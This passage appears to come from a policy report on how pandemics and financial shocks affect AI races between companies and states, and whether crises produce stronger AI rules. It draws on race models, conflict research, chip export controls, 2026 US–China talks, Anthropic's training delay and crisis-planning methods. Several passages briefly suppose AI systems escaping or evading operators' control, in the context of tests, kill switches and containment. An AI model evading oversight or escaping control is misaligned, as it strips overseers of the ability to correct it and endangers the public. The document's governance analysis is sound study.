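The laggard never wins in these cases, and the leader gives up safety only to avoid being overtaken. Raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the risk by half, even though neither team's technology changes. Delaying the laggard can cancel that increase, but delaying the leader by the same amount makes the risk much higher.

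### Knowing how strong the rival is

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less about one another. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and an upper limit. A higher limit makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners, which lowers the risk. The table below shows the results of their formulas with an upper limit of 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
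|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

A race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that can't tell whether it is behind doesn't know whether cutting corners would win the race or only add danger when it was already winning. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than one.

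In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a small lead improves a state's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. This changes the result about information, making secrecy safer than openness only when small leads are nearly decisive. When luck matters more, openness is safer, because states that can see they are far apart have little reason to take risks.

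Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles, compared with 40 American ones. A pandemic that stopped foreign visits and scientific conferences could make similar mistakes about AI more likely, though governments would still have satellites, spies and each other's published models.

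Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Risk was higher than when only the winner could cause one, partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. AI probably resembles this version, since a company in third place can still release a model that helps someone build a weapon.

### Why rivals sometimes hold back

Each team in these models makes a single choice, but real developers can watch one another and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits.

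If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond safety research, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pacing can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Pacing becomes easier when safety research is faster, when the danger is greater, and when companies care more about future profits.

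Shocks could affect all three. A pandemic that kept safety researchers at home would slow their work, and a company near default would care less about profits ten years away. Both changes favour racing. But a shock that made AI itself more dangerous, for example by leaving power companies without staff to fend off an attack, would give the two AI companies a stronger reason to pause.

That last effect depends on the companies being able to wait. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner gains such an advantage that competitors race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The two models give different results partly because they assume different losses for a company that comes second. A company that expects the winner to take the whole market can't pause as it could if it expected to catch up later.

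Trust also affects whether companies stop racing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and considers two companies that would each stop if the other did, but suspect that the other might never stop. They race until disaster strikes if suspicion is strong, but almost always stop if trust is high. At middling levels of trust, detecting a rival's stop faster can backfire at first, because each company would rather see the other stop before it does.

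Later work also suggests that the effect of a wider lead, which made the race safer in the third row of the worked example, depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states use a technology before they know how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard takes this step only once it has caught up. But when hostility is high, a larger gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this line of research. A shock that increased hostility and set one side back could therefore be more dangerous than the worked example suggests.

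A financial crisis changes both the number of companies and how much each can spend. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more companies makes the resulting AI more dangerous, so a crash that left two or three companies would reduce the danger in that respect. Less money per company always delays advanced AI, but its effect on safety reverses when the number of companies passes a critical level. Above that level, companies race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

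There is little evidence on whether people behave as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely, or one and a half steps unsafely and earn more. Each unsafe move raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

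Both predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. People were no more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. They also seemed to take more risks when behind, but that result was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

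Patterns found after an experiment's main predictions fail need a new experiment to confirm them. The setback in this experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt others too. If the first pattern does hold for AI developers, a shock could affect companies it doesn't hit directly, because a company that cut its tests to survive would encourage its rivals to cut theirs.

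### Whether shocks make rivals more hostile

Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish two sources of enmity. States may already be hostile to each other, or the technology may give the winner so much power that even a fairly friendly state would fear losing. A shock could increase enmity from either source. For example, if one country's AI produced the first vaccine in a pandemic, other governments might become more afraid of falling behind, even if they were no more hostile to that country than before.

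Most research on whether shocks cause conflict concerns the climate. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, combined 60 studies, nearly all of which compared each place with itself at different times. This avoids mistaking other differences between places for effects of their weather. For each standard deviation (a unit based on how much a place's climate normally varies) towards hotter weather or more extreme rainfall, the median estimates were a 14 per cent rise in violence between groups and a 4 per cent rise in violence between individuals. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2014), in *Climate and Conflict*, put the figures for heat lower, at 11.3 and 2.4 per cent. These are relative increases, so a 14 per cent rise would take a 5 per cent chance of civil war only to 5.7 per cent.

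Critics object that researchers look for a link between climate and conflict where there is already fighting. *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research* (Adams, Ide and colleagues, 2018) found that, other things being equal, studies mention countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths almost three times as often as countries with fewer. Adams and colleagues think this research overstates the link and can't explain why many places stay peaceful when the climate changes. Hsiang replied that they had not shown "that anybody else who came before made an error" (quoted in *The Sophomore Curse*, Political Violence at a Glance).

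Both sides are partly right. A study that compares hot and cooler years in Mali can correctly measure the effect there, regardless of why the researcher chose Mali. But the result may not apply to a rich and stable country. This limit matters a great deal for racing between states, because the United States and China have the most advanced AI.

Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, tried to settle the wider dispute by interviewing 11 leading researchers for six to eight hours each and then bringing them together for two days. The group included Burke and others who had reached different conclusions. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 per cent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. On average, they thought climate had substantially raised the risk in 5 per cent of conflicts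 so far. They put the probability of a substantial increase in risk at 13 per cent with about 2°C of warming and 26 per cent with about 4°C.

The experts considered poverty, weak governments, inequality between groups and recent fighting much more important than climate in causing conflict. They were also unsure how climate affects conflict. A drought can make joining a rebellion more attractive to a farmer with no crop, but it can also keep people too busy finding food to fight.

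Mach and colleagues excluded wars between states, and Hsiang and colleagues measured conflict ranging from assault to civil war. Neither study shows that a climate disaster would make the American and Chinese governments more hostile to each other. A drought could do so indirectly by contributing to a civil war in which they backed opposite sides, but the extra risk would be a small part of an already small effect.

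COVID-19 is more direct evidence of how governments treat one another in a crisis. By late April 2020, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports, mostly of medical supplies, because of the pandemic. Germany banned mask exports in early March while Italy, its ally, was appealing for help. Germany relaxed the ban within weeks, after the European Union introduced common controls on exports to the rest of the world.

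The same pattern lasted longer with vaccines. COVAX, an international scheme to share them, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but only reached 1 billion in January 2022. Rich countries had signed contracts for much of the early supply. India, whose Serum Institute was meant to be COVAX's largest supplier, stopped most exports in spring 2021 during its own wave of infections.

Scientists were more willing to share knowledge than governments were to share goods. A team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai released the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later. But the *South China Morning Post* reported that the authorities ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification" the day after the release.

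Rivals might share a method for detecting dangerous AI models even in a crisis, because they can still use it themselves, just as a scientist who publishes a pathogen's genome still has it. Advanced AI chips are more like vaccine doses, since a government that gives some away has fewer for its own citizens. Many AI discoveries are harder to classify because they make a system both safer and more capable. *The IAEA Solution* describes how a leader can sometimes prevent a race by sharing some discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a riskier technology. When the rewards for coming first are high, this works only for some sizes of gap between the two.

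American opinion of China became much worse during the pandemic. The Pew Research Center found that 73 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable view of China in summer 2020, up from 60 per cent in spring 2019. But the figure had already risen by 13 points between 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic, which may have kept the trend going or added little to it.

Financial crises can make governments protect their own industries too. In November 2008 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, promised not to raise new trade barriers for a year. Many of them soon broke the promise in small ways, but nothing like the tariff war of the 1930s followed. Governments might find it harder to hold back now. Survey respondents in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranked economic confrontation between states as the greatest immediate risk. The report also gives a plausible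 reason for hostility to grow: governments take more hostile steps on trade when they think international rules are weakening, and those steps weaken the rules further. Sanctions already target the AI and chip industries.

### From the chip shortage to export controls

One chain of events seems to lead directly from the pandemic to the AI race. A shortage of chips stopped car factories in 2021. In August 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act provided about $52.7 billion, mainly for chip factories and research in the United States. That October the Commerce Department barred companies from selling the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making advanced chips, to China without a licence.

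Much of this account doesn't fit the dates. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020, after pressure from American officials. Members of Congress introduced the original bill for chip subsidies that June, before car makers had run short of chips. Congress authorised the subsidies on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence law, but didn't yet fund them. Its members were already worried about China's growing chip industry and about relying on factories in Taiwan, which China claims.

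The chip shortage probably helped to secure the subsidies. Idle car plants gave members of Congress from manufacturing states a reason to support spending that had previously been a matter for defence specialists. President Biden ordered a review of supply chains in February 2021 and met chip and car makers in April, and the Senate voted for $52 billion in June. The two houses then spent a year arguing over the rest of the package. The final version got 64 votes in the Senate, where it needed 60 to end debate. Losing five supporters could have blocked it, but nobody can know whether five would have voted differently without the shortage.

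The Act's contents look more like a response to rivalry. Of the $39 billion for factories, Congress set aside only $2 billion for the older chips that car makers had lacked. Companies that took the money had to agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years.

The shortage explains even less about the export controls. The United States had restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei since 2019. That year it also pressed the Dutch government to stop the company ASML from shipping its most advanced chip-making machine to China. The Commerce Department justified the rules of October 2022 by pointing to China's use of chips for weapons and surveillance. A few weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. At most, the shortage may have shown officials how few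 companies the chip industry depends on, and so how much power they could gain by controlling those companies' sales.

The rivalry between the United States and China also made the pandemic's chip shortage worse. Huawei stockpiled chips in 2020 before tighter American rules took effect. When the United States restricted SMIC, China's largest chip maker, some of its customers turned to other suppliers, which were already busy.

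The evidence suggests that the pandemic helped secure funding for American chip factories, and perhaps got them built sooner, but that the export controls would probably have come anyway. The factories have had little time to affect AI, since TSMC's first Arizona plant started mass production only in late 2024.

The controls have probably had more effect on the race. They may have increased the American lead by leaving Chinese developers with fewer chips, but they may also have increased enmity. China challenged them at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the next summer it restricted its own exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety doesn't change if the lead and enmity rise in the same proportion, but nobody can measure either one well enough to check whether they have.

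### Talks and a pause in 2026

Events in autumn 2026 showed that rivalry does not rule out restraint. Earlier that year, Chatham House had said that competition between the United States and China was bringing discussions on global AI governance to a standstill. It saw little reason for the United States to accept international limits on an industry it could regulate at home, and it judged that China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to its companies' models and training methods.

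After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. As Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

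The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Even a written promise would be hard to check, because a country could break it by changing software that inspectors never see.

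The incident channel may be more useful in a shock than the promises. If AI agents attacked hospitals during a pandemic, each government might suspect the other, and a quick call could prevent retaliation for a criminal group's attack. The channel would help only if both governments kept answering calls, and in spring 2020 American and Chinese officials were publicly blaming each other's countries for the virus.

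In September Amodei called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools this would require. Critics warned that government involvement could mainly protect the leading companies.

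On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). He said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

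Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. One would expect a small effect when rivals keep working and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the danger depends only on the most advanced company, so a pause by one of several companies near the front achieves little unless the others slow down too.

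The delay might still matter if it persuaded other developers that Anthropic would stop when it said it would. Such trust determines the outcome in *Racing to Ruin*. But outsiders can't easily see what a company is doing with its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh found that this secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company can gain a larger lead before its rival notices.

Anthropic made this choice during a boom. A financial crisis or a pandemic would make a six-week delay harder to justify, and rivals aware of this would have less reason to believe a promise to pause.

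## When crises lead to stronger rules

A crisis can make restraint harder to justify, but it can also lead governments to accept rules they have resisted for years. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across Europe. Five months later, states on both sides of the Cold War adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries about a nuclear accident and one on helping them respond. If a pandemic or a financial crash led governments to accept stronger rules for AI, the factor for oversight in the first worked example would fall below 1.

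### How a shock opens the way to reform

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. John Kingdon, who made the idea well known, thought major reform needs a problem that officials recognise, a workable proposal and favourable politics at the same time. Researchers call the period when all three coincide a policy window, and it is usually short.

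Most of the time, policy changes little. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes one explanation, the "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and who has a say in it. A few AI developers have some of this control because they hold most of the information about what their models can do. A focusing event, such as a crisis, can weaken a policy monopoly. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, such events can reveal harm and mobilise people to fix the failure behind it. Politicians who would normally block a reform may also fear being blamed for the next disaster.

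But attention to one problem takes attention away from others. Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, argued in a 2018 workshop paper that Kingdon's original definition was too broad. The narrower definition describes an unpredictable event that "bowls over everything on the agenda". Such an event could push a proposal for AI rules off the agenda.

### The Chatham House argument

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper published in March. They think that rivalry between the United States and China and weak international institutions make binding global rules close to impossible now. Rapid progress may become possible only when inaction does governments and companies too much harm to ignore, and a crisis caused by AI could bring that about. They don't want a crisis, and they call their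 approach second-best. They want to prepare because crises frequently produce rules, and those rules may be bad if nobody has prepared better ones.

In their account, four conditions determine whether a crisis leads to effective rules.

- People have to understand the event as a shared danger that calls for an exceptional response, rather than as an isolated failure.
- Somebody needs the authority to act quickly, and others have to accept that authority as legitimate.
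- Channels for turning decisions into action, such as legal mandates and international forums, have to exist already, because crises rarely create them from scratch.
- Enough of the main players need an interest in keeping the reform after the emergency.

The paper's best example of a crisis that led to stronger rules is the financial crisis of 2008. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries could act quickly. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Banking supervisors agreed on Basel III, a set of standards that makes banks hold more capital to absorb losses. Banks that score above a threshold for their importance to the financial system now automatically face closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Poorer countries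 had little influence over these rules, even though the crisis had hurt them too.

However, states apply the Basel III standards through their own laws. The standards are not a treaty, and the committee that wrote them has no legal power over states. The case therefore gives more reason to expect common AI standards after a crisis than binding global rules.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 led to less change. This ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost England's health service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but Wilkinson and colleagues accept that the attack produced very little international governance. They say it helped clarify that states must not attack hospitals and other critical services. However, the United Nations norms they cite date from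 2015, so WannaCry can only have strengthened support for them.

Wilkinson and colleagues treat COVID-19 as a warning. The pandemic was urgent and affected every country, but governments disputed where the virus came from, blamed one another and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had no power to make them cooperate.

### The Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 led to an international agreement, but slowly. WHO's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate it and adopted the main text in May 2025. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy, told them the United States would not take part, according to UN Geneva's *nations adopt historic pledge guard against future pandemics* (2025).

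No country can sign the agreement yet, because WHO's members have not settled an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from this material. Once the World Health Assembly adopts the annex, countries can sign and ratify the agreement, which WHO says will take effect 30 days after 60 countries have ratified it.

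Negotiators planned to have the annex ready for the May 2026 Assembly. In November they were still debating its basic design (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). African countries want a system in which each country or region keeps control of its samples and data, and manufacturers sign contracts to use them. After two weeks of talks, a co-chair from Brazil described considerable progress on both sides of the bargain (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May 2027*, 2026).

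Negotiators disagree about how much the delay matters. In September, one of the agreement's architects warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch (2026), *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*). After talks that month, a few delegations said there was no reason to rush when so much was at stake (Ramakrishnan (2026), *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). A hurried annex could fail in the next outbreak. But even if the negotiators meet their new deadline, they will finish more than seven years after the pandemic began, and the fear that started the talks has mostly gone.

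### Crises that changed little

People remember some crises partly because reform followed, so a list of famous cases makes reform look more common than it is. Wilkinson and colleagues reduce this problem by including COVID-19 as a failure, but three cases are too few to show which conditions matter. Other warnings of future danger led to very different results.

| Event | What already existed | International result |
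|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | A general treaty on the ozone layer, about two months old | The Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty, in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Two binding treaties in five months |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | The same agency and both Chernobyl treaties | A non-binding action plan |
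| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | WHO | No new binding agreement |

The International Atomic Energy Agency existed during all three nuclear accidents, so its existence can't explain why only Chernobyl led to treaties. Three Mile Island released very little radiation, and the United States could correct the failures itself. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, and no treaty had required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours, an obvious gap that states could fill at little expense. Fukushima received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but the duty to warn already existed by then, and stricter rules for reactors would have cost much more. After an AI crisis, states might similarly find it easier to agree on a duty to tell other countries about an escaped system than on a limit on building one.

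In response to the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl, operators around the world copied the idea. Similarly, even if a small AI accident leads to no treaty, it could produce an arrangement that governments adopt after a larger accident.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined disasters whether or not reform followed. It compared the floods, storms and other disasters that 85 countries suffered between 2007 and 2011 with the countries' progress on 22 kinds of preventive work over the next four years. Neither the number of disasters nor their severity generally predicted more progress. If anything, countries that suffered more than usual improved slightly less. Chile and Japan, for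 example, had similarly severe disasters by their own past standards, but Chile reported great progress and Japan almost none.

Recovery may have taken money and staff away from prevention. However, governments scored their own progress, and those that had just suffered a disaster may have judged themselves more harshly. Averaging scores over many activities could also hide one important new law. Still, the study is good evidence that harm does not reliably lead to reform, even in the field where it occurred.

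### Shocks with no AI cause

Wilkinson and colleagues assume that AI causes the crisis. In the cases they discuss, reform came in the field that had failed: banking after 2008, computer security after WannaCry and, slowly, disease control after COVID-19. A natural pandemic or an ordinary financial crash would give legislators no obvious reason to regulate AI.

COVID-19 did not stop the European Union from working on its AI Act. The European Commission promised a law on AI in 2019, before the pandemic, and proposed the Act in April 2021. The work might have gone faster without the virus, but there is no sign that the virus prompted it.

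The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 demonstrated what AI could do, and it apparently did more to strengthen AI rules than the COVID-19 pandemic. Within little more than a year, European negotiators had agreed to add rules for general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act, and Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes.

The history of online privacy suggests that a shock can also push regulation of a technology off the political agenda. In May 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a law to protect online privacy. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress turned to security and expanded surveillance. That October the commission's new chairman said it was too soon for a privacy law, and Congress did not pass a general one in the next two decades. The attacks were only part of the reason, since the new administration was already less keen on regulating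 business.

Kingdon noticed that a policy window in one field sometimes opens another in a neighbouring field. Pandemics are closely related to one AI risk, that AI could help people make biological weapons. Suspicion that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory contributed to President Trump's order of May 2025 restricting research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The order also directed officials to revise the screening of synthetic DNA purchases, one of the safeguards against misuse of AI in biology. Another pandemic could therefore strengthen the rules on biological misuse without strengthening those on loss of control of AI. A hurricane or drought has no comparable link to AI rules, except perhaps through data centres' use of power and water.

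These few cases suggest that a shock unrelated to AI would be more likely to delay most AI rules than to strengthen them. Even a crisis that AI did cause might not lead to stronger rules if its origin remained disputed, as COVID-19's has. Scientists could trace Chernobyl's fallout to a Soviet reactor, but if AI agents froze a payment system, it might be unclear whether the bank, the developer or an unknown attacker was responsible.

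### Preparing before the shock

Preparation can help governments use a policy window, and it can stop a shock from weakening existing safeguards. Having a draft ready saves time, which matters because attention fades. Suppose, for illustration, that a window has a 5 per cent chance of closing each month. Negotiators who need five months, as they did after Chernobyl, would have a 77 per cent chance of finishing in time (0.95⁵). Those who need 41 months, the time from the decision to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement to the adoption of its main text, would have a 12 per cent chance.

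Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want states to draft AI agreements in advance, in separate parts that they can combine to suit whatever happens. Their example is the phase-down of HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate. An American-led plan was ready years before countries agreed to act in 2016. No sudden disaster prompted that decision, so the example shows only that a draft saves time once governments want to act. Drafts also favour whoever wrote them. The US Justice Department, for example, had wanted some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers for years before the attacks of 2001 gave it the chance to get them.

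To stop a shock from weakening safeguards, legislators could name a few tests that no emergency order can suspend, such as tests of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or would evade its operators' control. Similarly, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments restrict some rights in an emergency, but not the right to be free from torture. Some governments torture people anyway, so a rule protecting AI tests would also need courts or regulators to enforce it. Legislators could still repeal the rule, but they would have to do so openly, whereas an agency can waive a requirement with a notice. The FDA kept its requirement for two months of vaccine safety data in 2020 without a rule of this kind, but a weaker agency might need one.

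A testing rule is useless if nobody can run the tests. A regulator could keep working through a pandemic if it had secure remote access to models, trained reserve staff and a budget that ministers couldn't divert. The American bank stress tests of 2009 are good evidence that regulators can do demanding work during a crisis. Between February and May, officials tested whether the 19 largest bank holding companies could survive a deeper recession, and found that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Publishing the results helped to calm investors, partly because the government had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise its own, so officials could report a weakness without causing a collapse. An AI regulator might need a similar guarantee, such as temporary funding for a developer whose launch it delays.

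Proposed powers to shut down dangerous AI also need working equipment and practice. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend kill switches and also circuit breakers, which trip automatically when a model starts to produce a dangerous output. American stock exchanges introduced automatic halts after the crash of 1987, and in March 2020 these stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days. China introduced its own version in January 2016, but the regulator suspended it in the first week. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped. A trial of an AI shutdown should therefore include the hospitals and banks that use the system, because their reaction could cause as much trouble as the halt itself.

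Britain's National Audit Office found that before the WannaCry cyberattack, the health department had a plan for such attacks but had not tested it locally, so at first it was unclear who should lead the response. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because they had no central advice. But testing a plan helps only if someone acts on the results. Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016, and the government had still not carried out many of the recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

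Rivals also need a way to talk during a shock, such as the American–Chinese channel for AI incidents. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line, and their leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their forces were doing. But in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Contacts between technical experts may be more likely to continue during a crisis, since they attract less political attention. Such informal contacts helped companies and British officials share information quickly during WannaCry, though the people involved were not rivals.

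### Planning around capabilities

A government can't take every precaution. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose among precautions without predicting which crisis will happen. Governments that rank dangers by likelihood can prepare for the wrong one. Pandemic flu topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain had not planned for a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

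Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as an action that a government can apply to a target, such as containing a deployed model. They test each capability against four kinds of scenario: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. Within each kind, they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm.

For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, an assessor judges whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could provide it in time without preparation, and whether anything could replace it. The assessor then rates its effectiveness and side effects. A cautious government can use the results to find capabilities that help in many scenarios and do little harm, while a government most worried about extreme cases can look for capabilities that nothing else could replace.

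In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of their 65 capabilities and judged that all but one would generally need preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no substitutes, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most selection methods. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, containing deployed models ranked first.

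As cheap first steps, they recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which developers, suppliers and allied regulators would take part in a response. They read the Chatham House cases as showing that governments built such networks during the crises. Wilkinson and colleagues put more weight on what already existed. The 2008 crisis fits both views, since G20 finance ministers had been meeting since 1999 but the group's leaders first met in November 2008.

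Mengesha and colleagues call the pilot's numbers illustrative because the team did the ratings itself and rated each capability at most twice. The method also assumes a generally competent government, and its scenarios don't vary by whether the country is already dealing with another crisis. Adding that as a fourth yes-or-no feature would double the number of scenarios, but it would help planners find the capabilities that would fail if half the staff were ill.

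### When caution costs lives

Tests that officials can't waive could delay an AI system that would save lives in a pandemic. As the example of the hospital tools showed, even a small chance of an irreversible disaster can justify a delay, but how small depends on the length and accuracy of the test. Suppose the system would save b lives a day and the test takes t days. Let p be the chance that the system would cause a catastrophe, d the chance that the test would reveal the danger, and L the number of people the catastrophe would kill. The test saves more lives than it costs if

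p × d × L > b × t

In this invented example, the system would save 100 lives a day, a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, and the test has an even chance of revealing the danger.

| Length of test | Lives lost to delay | Test is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 2,800 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 3 days | 300 | 1 in 17,000 |

Keeping trained testers on standby could make the shorter test possible, which would greatly reduce the delay a strict rule causes. But standby staff cost money in ordinary years, when governments look for savings. The rule shouldn't apply to a tool that only schedules nurses, because the chance of it causing a catastrophe is close to zero.

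The FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020, nine days after Britain did, when more than 2,000 Americans were dying of the disease each day. Doses were scarce and took weeks to give protection, so an earlier start would have prevented only a small share of those deaths, but the agency still faced heavy pressure to move faster. An AI regulator that enforced a four-week test under the same conditions would face at least as much pressure, and legislators might repeal the rule. They would have less reason to repeal it if it covered only the most dangerous systems and the test took three days.
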